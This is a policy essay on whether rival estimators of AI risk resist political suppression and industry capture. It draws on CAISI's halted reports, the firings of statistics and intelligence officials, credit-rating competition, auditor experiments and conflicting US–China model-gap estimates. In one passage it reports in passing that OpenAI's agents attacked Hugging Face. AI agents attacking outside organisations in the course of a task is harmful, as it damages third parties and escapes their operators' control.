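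The government also had a security argument. Officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and attackers might use a public ranking to choose which model to try. But a score reveals much less than a list of working attacks, and CAISI could have withheld the dangerous details and published the rest.

In July CAISI nonetheless put its name to a joint report that bears on how far Chinese models trail American ones. This seems to conflict with what ABC News reported in November, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the reported instruction may have been narrower. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described it as covering reports on the capabilities of "leading AI models", and ABC News wrote that Congress had asked about missing reports on "certain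 AI systems". Officials may therefore have stopped the routine reports on leading American models but allowed one about Chinese competitors. They may also have made a single exception because other bodies were involved in the report. The government has not published the instruction, so outsiders can't tell which happened. If officials did choose by subject, the public would get a lopsided picture even if every published figure were accurate.

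Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman was still acting head in early November.

Congress asked why the reports had stopped. ABC News dates Congress's questions to August, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had already written to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). His office argued that publishing more of CAISI's research would help American developers of models and benchmarks. A question from the president's own party is harder to dismiss as opposition politics, but CAISI had still not resumed its reports by November.

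Cairncross's office also held back the rules for testing. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released its framework under the order. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. Outsiders therefore can't see the test results or the rules for choosing which models the government tests.

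In November, two former officials described an informal reporting line to the White House. This line is hard to oversee because it may leave no written order for Congress or an inspector to request.

These accounts show officials controlling who led the centre and what it could publish. None shows that anyone changed a finding, but such control would make a change harder to detect.

### Can closeness to the president help?

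Some people defend the new reporting line. The centre is short of prominence and money, and they told ABC News that bringing it closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more funding.

Britain offers some support for this argument. UK AISI grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. That access helped the task force recruit researchers and get developers' attention. But the institute published many of its test results, so outsiders could judge its work. The American centre moved closer to the White House after it stopped most of its public reporting, and in November it still had the same budget. An estimator could have both direct access to the president and a legal right to publish, which would give it influence without making its findings depend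 on the president's approval.

### Two dismissals in 2025

President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 in March 2025 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, on the argument that the gang was acting for Venezuela's government. In April the National Intelligence Council concluded that the Venezuelan government probably wasn't directing the gang. FBI analysts agreed with most of this but thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members travel to the United States.

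The Freedom of the Press Foundation obtained the assessment through a records request and published it in early May. About a week later, according to The Week's *Gabbard fires intelligence chiefs after Venezuela report*, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and its vice chair, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard said she was fighting politicization. The New York Times then described emails in which her acting chief of staff had asked for a rewrite so that critics could not use the document against her or the president, but the council had kept its conclusion.

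Several agencies had contributed to the assessment, and the text included the FBI's partial disagreement. This did not protect the two officials who led the work. The agencies all answered to the same president, and the public learned of their judgement through a records law.

On 1 August the president fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier the bureau had reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July, and had cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. The president called the numbers rigged but offered no evidence. Career staff compile the figures, and the commissioner normally sees them only shortly before their release.

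The next report was weaker still, showing a gain of 22,000 jobs in August and revising June's figure to a loss of 13,000. The staff had kept their methods and publication date, so removing the agency's head did not change the estimate. By then the president had nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist who had suggested suspending the monthly report, to replace McEntarfer. The president withdrew the nomination at the end of September amid doubts in the Senate.

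The payroll company ADP also publishes its own monthly estimate of private employment, which would have made a falsified government number easier to spot. But ADP periodically adjusts its figures to match the bureau's fuller count, which comes from unemployment insurance records. If officials corrupted that count, some of the error would eventually carry over into ADP's estimate.

### The Energy Department's friendlier rival

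Climate change provides the clearest case of officials using a second estimator as a political tool. In April 2025 the administration dismissed nearly 400 volunteer authors who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, which Congress requires. Around the same time, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers for a Climate Working Group, all known for arguing that mainstream science overstates the danger of warming. They had about two months to write a draft.

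They published their report in July, arguing that warming caused by carbon dioxide would probably do less economic damage than most people believe. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for many of the agency's climate rules.

Wright defended the report as a way to open up debate, and the department invited public comments. More than 85 scientists replied with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the group of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting research. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government, concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since strengthened.

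The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists also sued. Federal law requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership and generally to meet in public, but the working group was not balanced and did not meet in public. The department disbanded it in September, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law. The EPA withdrew its finding the next month anyway, but relied on legal arguments instead of the group's science.

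By July 2025, officials had halted the work of a large group on climate science and promoted a small working group whose conclusions they could predict. Counting estimators would have made this look like an improvement, because the government now had a second opinion. As with Team B, the organizers picked the working group's members for their known views. The group also reported just when the government needed support for a decision.

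The same thing won't necessarily happen to the AI risk report that the president has commissioned from his science and technology council, and its authors may disagree among themselves. But if CAISSI, as the centre is now called, can't publish its own findings, the council's report could become the executive branch's only detailed public account of the risks.

### Optimism in official budget forecasts

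Single cases can mislead because the news covers dismissals but not uneventful years. Budget forecasts provide a broader test, since politicians usually prefer optimistic ones. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with actual outcomes. The table shows the average bias.

| How far ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by | Annual growth too optimistic by |
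|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| Two years | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| Three years | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

Any forecast gets less accurate further ahead, but the errors in an honest forecast should fall on both sides of the truth. The errors in these forecasts fell increasingly on one side the further ahead they went. Frankel suggested that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. If so, an estimate of AI risk over ten years would be easier to distort than an estimate of next month's test scores.

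Part of the bias may be bad luck, because most of the data come from a short period that included the recession of 2008 and 2009, which few forecasters expected. Frankel's stronger evidence comes from comparing countries. Euro members, which had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, made more biased forecasts than other countries. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro governments that broke the limit kept forecasting that they would soon be back under it. Private forecasters were less reluctant to predict a breach. In this case outside estimates could expose the bias, though they didn't stop governments from using their own.

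A second estimator is less useful when it makes the same mistake as the first. Frankel criticized the White House for claiming in 2001 that the next ten years would bring surpluses of nearly $5 trillion, a claim that helped it win support for tax cuts. The outlook soon changed to a deficit of similar size. But the Congressional Budget Office, which didn't answer to the president, had projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion that January. Its independence protected it from White House pressure, but it still shared the optimism of the time.

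Chile was Frankel's main exception. Its forecasts were not too optimistic even in good years, and those made one year ahead underestimated growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Frankel explained that independent panels of experts have estimated the long-run trends behind Chile's budget since 2000. The experts submit separate figures, and the finance ministry drops the extremes and averages the rest. Several estimates therefore feed into one official forecast, and the fixed formula keeps ministers from choosing the figure they like. However, one country is weak evidence, and forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa also avoided the usual optimism.

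### Who chooses the forecasters

Krause, Lewis and Douglas examined revenue forecasts by governors' budget offices in all 50 American states from 1987 to 2002 in *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (2006). The average error was 7.1%. After adjusting for economic and political differences, they found that errors were about 4 percentage points smaller where budget offices hired staff on merit than where superiors could hire and fire them at will.

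How a state chose its budget director made no clear difference by itself. States that combined a politically appointed director with merit staff had an average error of 6.3%, against 7.5% in the others, before any adjustment. The opposite mix, in which a department head chose the director and the staff lacked civil service protection, was rare but had an even lower average error of 4.4%. Krause and colleagues thought that protected officials tend to be too cautious and political appointees too optimistic, so each can correct the other. These findings are a stronger argument for protecting an AI estimator's technical staff than for removing politicians' influence over who leads them.

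The same study tested whether competition helps. More than three-quarters of the cases had at least one other forecast, such as one from a legislative office or a consensus group. The governor's forecast was no more accurate in those cases than in the rest. Having a rival forecast was estimated to increase its error by about half a point, which is small enough to be chance. A rival forecast may still have helped legislators by giving them another figure to use, but it doesn't seem to have disciplined the governor's forecasters.

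Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2012), in *Politics Can Limit Policy Opportunism in Fiscal Institutions*, then compared the states' official forecasts from 1987 to 2008, whichever body made them. The table shows how much more optimistic each kind of forecaster was than a consensus group, as a percentage of actual revenue. The three comparisons come from separate statistical models, so figures can be compared only within each model.

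| Comparison | Forecaster | Extra optimism |
|---|---|---|
| By branch | Legislature | 3.4 points |
| | Governor | 0.7 points |
| By governor's prospects | In a final permitted term | 4.4 points |
| | Under term limits, but not in the final term | 2.6 points |
| | No term limit | −2.0 points |
| By party control, for legislatures | One party holds both branches | 8.0 points |
| | Governor faces a legislature of the other party | 5.4 points |
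| | The parties split the legislature | 5.6 points |

Only the governors' figure for a final term is clearly distinguishable from a consensus group's. Governors who will soon leave office plausibly worry less about a future shortfall. An official who expects to leave before an AI risk becomes visible is similarly tempted to worry less about it.

Divided control made legislatures' forecasts about 2.5 percentage points less optimistic, or roughly $125 million for a state with $5 billion in revenue. The comparison is especially useful because every legislature in the study that made the official forecast faced a rival one from the governor. Under one-party rule, nobody in power had much reason to use the rival forecast, but when another party held a branch or a chamber, someone could make it politically damaging to ignore.

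These differences are in optimism rather than accuracy, as a very cautious forecast can also be wrong. The study also found that forecasts were 2.3 to 3.7 points more optimistic in states that had to base their budgets on them, although the evidence for this is weaker. Giving an AI estimate legal force could likewise increase the incentive to distort it.

### When a rival keeps information public

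A rival estimator's ability to keep information public depends largely on who controls that estimator. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of silencing any one estimator. Its chance of silencing two is 9% if it has to pressure each separately, but still 30% if a single order can silence both.

| Estimate under pressure | Possible rival | Same chief? | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 2002 | State and Energy departments | Yes | A version that left out the State Department's main dissent |
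| Cost of the Medicare drug bill, 2003 | Congressional Budget Office | No | The office's lower estimate, but not the actuary's before the vote |
| Venezuelan gang, 2025 | FBI and other agencies | Yes | The assessment, through a records request |
| Cost of the tax bill, 2025 | Congressional Budget Office | No | Estimates on both baselines |
| Climate science, 2025 | National Academies and universities | No | Detailed replies within two months |
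| CAISI's reports, 2026 | NSA | Yes | No regular replacement |
| | UK AISI | No | British findings, but not CAISI's |

Competing estimators under the same chief did little by themselves to keep information public. Those elsewhere did better, but they could publish only what they knew. In 2003 the administration was hiding the Medicare actuary's estimate. Congress's own office was independent, but its estimate was lower, so it didn't reveal the hidden figure. UK AISI can tell Americans what it finds in a model but not what CAISI found. Washington also has some control over UK AISI's access, as the 17-day interruption in September showed. And an estimator in another branch still answers to people who may turn against it, as Congress did when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

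These cases offer little evidence that having a rival estimator protected anyone's job. Firing one estimator achieves less if another publishes the same bad news. But leaders may also dismiss people out of anger or to warn others, and a second estimate won't necessarily deter that.

More estimators also give officials more estimates to choose from. Suppose five unbiased estimators each forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive, with independent errors that are typically 6 months. Their average will typically be off by 2.7 months. If a minister always quotes the latest of the five dates, that date will be about 7 months too late on average, even though every estimator is honest. With two estimators, it will be about 3.4 months too late.

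Requiring all the estimates to be published together, on a date set in advance, would make that kind of selection easy to see. It would also help against suppression, because people would notice a missing estimate. If a scheduled jobs report failed to appear, for example, it would be news the same day. CAISI had no publication schedule, so a reader of its website could not have distinguished an order to stop publishing from a slow month.

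## Whether several estimators are harder for industry to capture

A fixed publication date limits what ministers can do to an estimate, but companies can influence it while evaluators are still working on it. Capture, the bending of an estimate to suit the industry being assessed, doesn't require a bribe. An evaluator who hopes to test a company's next model, or to work there one day, may word a bad finding gently without being asked. Economic theory gives reasons to expect that adding a second estimator could either reduce capture or make it worse.

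### What the theory predicts

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who would hide what they learn in return for a favour. Splitting the monitoring among several such regulators can protect the public, because each of them then knows less about what its silence is worth. Here is an invented example:

1. A company's new model has two dangerous abilities, one in cyber and one in biology. If the government learns of either, it will delay the release, which costs the company $80 million. Learning of the other as well would cost the company another $20 million.
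2. A single office that discovers both knows that its silence is worth $100 million, so it can ask for favours up to that value.
3. If one office tests for cyber and another for biology, neither knows what the other has found. The cyber office's silence is worth $80 million if the biology office has nothing to report, but only $20 million if the biology office is about to report.
4. An office that wants to be sure of a deal can therefore ask for only $20 million, so the two offices can get $40 million between them.

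The government has to make honesty worth more to its officials than the favours, which is easier when the favours are worth $40 million rather than $100 million. This result depends on the two offices making only safe demands of this kind and not sharing information before they approach the company.

These two offices divide the work, so they aren't rival estimators. If both tested for both dangers, the company would have to silence both offices to hide either danger. That should protect the public at least as well as dividing the work does, unless the company can pressure both offices at once.

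Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made a different argument in *Advocates* (1999), which explains why a court might prefer two partisan lawyers to one neutral investigator. Imagine a government that tightens its controls on a model if it sees only evidence of danger, loosens them if it sees only evidence of safety, and otherwise leaves them alone. It can't observe how hard anyone has searched, so it pays a bonus when an inquiry leads to a change. Suppose a search on either side finds evidence 60% of the time.

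A neutral investigator who searches one side has a 60% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides cuts the chance to 48%, because finding evidence on both sides leaves the controls unchanged. The investigator therefore has a reason to search only one side, or to hide some of the evidence. An advocate who earns the bonus only if controls tighten has no chance of it without searching, and a 24% chance after searching if the opposing advocate searches too. The opposing advocate has the same incentive, so the government gets both searches. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, considers contracts that also reward the information itself, and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts.

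AI developers are already well-funded advocates for their own models, and they hold most of the evidence. The theory suggests governments need someone whose job is to look for danger, with enough access to find it. But Team B shows the risk of hiring people for their views. Advocates are useful only if the decision-maker hears both sides and each side can check the other's evidence.

A second office can also make both offices less diligent. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose how hard to work and may not share the aims of the politician who set them up. As a hypothetical example, suppose a thorough test catches a hidden danger 90% of the time and a quick test 50% of the time. Each office cares only that somebody catches the danger, and will run the thorough test only if that raises the chance of catching it by at least 30 percentage points.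 A single office would run the thorough test, because it adds 40 points. If there are two offices and their tests are independent, the thorough test adds at most 20 points, so both run the quick test and together catch the danger only 75% of the time.

| The other office | Chance of catching the danger if this office is quick | Chance if this office is thorough | Gain from the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
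| Doesn't exist | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Does a quick test | 75% | 95% | 20 points |
| Does a thorough test | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

An office working alone tests thoroughly and catches 90% of dangers. With two offices, neither finds the extra work worthwhile, and together they catch only 75%. Judging each office on the dangers it missed, even if the other caught them, would restore the 40-point gain from thorough testing, but that requires recording each office's findings separately. In Ting's model, duplication helps most when the agencies' aims differ from the politician's, and less when one agency already shares them. A second AI estimator should therefore be worth more if the first leans towards industry.

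### What happened when credit ratings got a third agency

Credit rating agencies are a useful comparison because they are private estimators of risk, and the companies they rate usually pay them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the American market. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, growing faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to study how the two older agencies' ratings changed with competition from 1995 to 2006.

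The older agencies rated firms more generously where Fitch gained share. A typical difference in Fitch's share, about 14 percentage points, was associated with a one-step higher rating, such as A instead of A−, for roughly one firm in five. After adjusting for firms' finances and lasting differences between them, the figure fell to about one in nine. The effect was stronger for firms with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

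The ratings also tracked bond prices less closely and became worse at separating risky firms from safe ones. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, firms with a low ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a high ("investment-grade") rating. They were only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations. Fitch did not grow faster in industries that were borrowing more. Firms' accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so defaults were not harder to predict there. They think the most likely cause is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects to lose business to rivals has less future income to protect by being strict. Its mistakes also take a long time to show, because agencies rate many bonds ten or even 20 years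 before they mature.

Later research disputes the main result. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) added controls for differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's growth and inflated ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* gives a more favourable view of competition in rating government debt. Becker and Milbourn themselves pointed to research in which a second agency improved the quality of insurance companies' ratings.

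A study of the analysts who forecast companies' profits found that competition reduced bias in their forecasts. Investors who use those forecasts pay for them indirectly, and the forecasts are soon proved right or wrong. Estimates of AI capabilities could resemble these forecasts if governments paid for the estimates and scored them quickly. Estimates of catastrophic risk are more like ratings of 20-year bonds, because it may take many years to find out whether they were right.

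### Shopping for the kindest estimate

A company shops for ratings when it approaches several agencies and uses only the most favourable result. Becker and Milbourn ruled this out as the cause of their findings, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't hide a bad rating by refusing to pay for it. If their result is right, publishing every rating did not stop the agencies from becoming more generous.

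Shopping for ratings was easier with mortgage-backed securities, because outsiders had too little information to rate them without the issuer's help. Banks could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the one offering the most favorable rating. In June 2008 the three main agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for these early reviews even if the bank hired another agency, and to disclose which deals they had reviewed.

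An AI developer that needed one certificate from any approved assessor would have the same choice. Suppose each assessor independently passes a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the developer can discard failures, adding assessors raises its chance of getting at least one pass from 20% with one assessor to 49% with three and 67% with five. But if every result is public and one failure is enough to stop a release, adding assessors lowers the chance that a dangerous model gets through, to less than 1% with three. This stricter rule would also stop more safe models.

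### When the government chooses and pays

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when a company no longer chooses its assessor. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. In the second year, the regulator also paid auditors for accuracy.

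The auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also relied on pollution readings that a second inspector could repeat within weeks, which is easier than repeating a judgement about an AI model's risk.

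Estimators paid by governments still have some reasons to be generous. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades of bonds they already own. Governments may also prefer favorable estimates of AI, because they use the models, want their own developers to beat foreign ones and benefit from the investment.

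### Four ways to influence an AI assessor

An AI company can influence official estimators without paying their salaries.

| What the company controls | How it could soften an estimate | Would a second estimator help? | What would reduce the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | It invites the lenient and leaves out the strict | Little, if the company decides who gets access | A legal right to test |
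| Future jobs | Evaluators avoid offending a likely employer | Little, if both recruit from the same few companies | A waiting period before joining a company they assessed |
| Free computing power | An estimator can't afford to test without it | Yes, if the second has its own budget | Public money, or a levy on all developers |
| The right to review drafts | It removes the evidence that matters most | Little, if it reviews both reports | A neutral judge of what must stay secret |

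A company may have a legitimate reason to refuse access, such as a tester's poor security, and its reviewers may catch real mistakes in a draft. A waiting period could discourage good researchers from taking a government job. A second estimator helps least where the company can influence both in the same way, for example by removing the same evidence from both reports. A second team working under the same terms would have added little to METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

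Once a model is released to the public, an estimator can pay to use it as an ordinary customer would. The US road safety agency similarly buys cars from dealers for its crash tests, so a manufacturer can't send it a specially strengthened one. But the public model will still have the company's safeguards switched on, and the estimator may not learn much about how the company uses the model internally.

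Estimators also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

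OpenAI denied this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers were careless with secrets or more open than the company wanted. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

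That could happen whatever OpenAI's motive was. An employee who can't tell what they are allowed to share has a reason to say less to any evaluator, official or not, so having several evaluators would not solve the problem. A written agreement could list what staff may share and protect anyone who keeps to it. Companies could still punish real leaks.

OpenAI's request for more money for CAISI is harder to interpret. A company that wanted a weak assessor would have no obvious reason to seek more funding for it, and OpenAI could not later withdraw money that came from Congress. But the company might prefer a federal centre it knows to stricter state rules. According to ABC News, some critics worry that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". More funding would make the centre less dependent on developers for computing power and expertise, but would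 not give it a right to test or to publish.

### Letting the industry assess itself

The White House has so far relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company promised to set up internal controls and to work with an "independent external auditor" who would check them. A committee of the company's own board would then evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord said it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

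Six auditors for six companies would not provide competing estimates if each examined only its own client, because no two would assess the same model. Each auditor would also have a client to keep. The accord would then be closer to the Gujarat system before the experiment than to the one that replaced it.

The accord also encourages the companies to meet and set safety standards, which could lead to a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July the administration was already considering such a body to vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Jay Clayton, who chairs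 the Super Intelligence Force, once chaired the commission. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen predicted that Clayton would probably give the companies an implicit go-ahead.

Such a body could know a great deal about the technology, and rival companies have some reason to expose one another's failings. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that President Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other". But even rivals willing to report one another share an interest in undemanding standards. Nguyen thought nobody would trust the six companies to define safety, choose what to measure and decide who judges them.

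FINRA has protections that an AI version would lack at first. Nguyen credited its independent board, which includes public representatives, with guarding against capture by a few firms. FINRA also has thousands of members, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. If six AI companies funded a voluntary body equally, any one of them could cut its budget by a sixth by leaving.

Nguyen proposed adding members from hospitals, finance, government laboratories and public-interest groups, who could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the companies ignored them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, drew the stricter lesson from finance that self-regulators can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight. An industry body could reasonably share incident reports and agree on test formats. If it also certified its members' models, the government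 would need its own estimator to check the certificates.

### The rules that decide whether a second estimator helps

Three rules matter more than the number of estimators. An AI company should not choose its estimator, because an estimator who can lose the client has a reason to be lenient. All results should be published, except details that would help an attacker, because otherwise the company can show only the best one. Estimators also need a right of access. If a company can refuse to be tested, it can still choose its estimator by turning the others away.

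| Estimator | Who chooses it? | Who sees the results? | Does it have a right to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | The US government | Officials, with few public reports since June 2026 | No |
| UK AISI | The British government | The public, in many cases | No |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Mainly the Commission | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | METR and the company | The public, after redactions | No |
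| Auditors under the accord | The company | A committee of the company's board | Only by agreement |

The EU comes closest to securing access to models, but a right under European law may not be enough when a model is held in the United States. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the EU needed American permission for access it was seeking in early June.

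Congress could set all three rules without creating a new agency. It could require developers above a certain size to give access to any estimator on an official list, have the government assign two of them to each major model, and pay both from a common fund. Each would file its findings before seeing the other's, and both reports would come out on the same day. A company could still try to impress its estimators or hire them afterwards, but it could no longer replace a strict estimator or keep that estimator's report private.

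## Conflicting estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones

Anyone can test an open model without the developer's permission, but estimates still differed for V4, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026. DeepSeek put it three to six months behind the leading models, and CAISI put it about eight months behind. For Chinese models generally, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of seven months, while Stanford University's yearly AI survey reported a gap of 2.7%. Officials use such figures to judge whether export controls are working and how long hospitals and banks have before anyone can download a model that can hack as well as today's best models.

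### Four figures for four different gaps

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), applies its estimate of "approximately 3 to 6 months" only to standard reasoning tests, on which V4 fell slightly short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek judged agent tasks separately, and in its internal tests of them V4 approached Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about five months old.

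CAISI tested V4 in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI thought the results DeepSeek had published put V4 level with models only two months old, though DeepSeek itself interpreted those results less favorably.

Epoch AI used an index to compare the best Chinese and American models since 2023 and found gaps of between four and 14 months. It calculated the average gap, seven months, before V4's release. Using the same index, it also found that the best open models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

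The Stanford figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used scores from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the lower score, but that percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a close result, but it measures how well the models please voters. Stanford HAI also warned that a high position on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

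| Estimate | What it compares | Evidence | Covers V4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: 3 to 6 months | V4 and the leading models | Standard reasoning tests | Yes |
| CAISI: about 8 months | V4 and the leading American models | Nine tests in five domains | Yes |
| Epoch AI: 7 months on average | The best Chinese and American models since 2023 | An index of many benchmarks | No |
| Stanford HAI: 2.7% | ByteDance's best model and Claude Opus 4.6 | Users' votes | No |

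So all four figures could be right. The Council on Foreign Relations thought DeepSeek's range was broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

Later figures were also hard to compare. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. In September, Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's estimate that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

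### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI's software searches for the ability and difficulty values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For the V4 evaluation, that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

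On CAISI's published scale, 200 more points triples a model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure). V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. For a task that V4 solves half the time, this implies that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

- Opus 4.6 is 199 points higher, so its odds are about 3 to 1, or 75%.
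- GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher. Its odds are 3 multiplied by itself 2.3 times (3^2.3), or about 12.5 to 1, which is 93%.

CAISI estimated the lag by plotting each country's best models by release date and measuring how much earlier the American ones had reached the same level. GPT-5 was at about V4's level in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in April 2026, so the best American score rose by roughly 54 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 was 28 points either way, or about half a month at that rate. That margin doesn't include the effect of choosing different tests, which could be much larger.

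A lag measured in months also depends on how fast American models improve. If they had gained only 27 points a month, the same 460-point gap would have been a lag of about 17 months. The lag can therefore shrink when American progress speeds up, even if Chinese models are no closer in ability.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than the human exams that statisticians designed these tools for. The models' abilities may also form clusters.

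Epoch AI uses a similar curve but lets some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others, whereas CAISI assumes that all tasks separate them equally sharply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on Epoch's index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Both methods reduce a model to one number and draw on similar public benchmarks, so their close estimates confirm each other less strongly than estimates from two unrelated methods would.

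### Where V4 fell behind

CAISI's results for individual tests show that V4's lag was very uneven.

| Test | Can outsiders get the questions? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT (mathematics) | Yes | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
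| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
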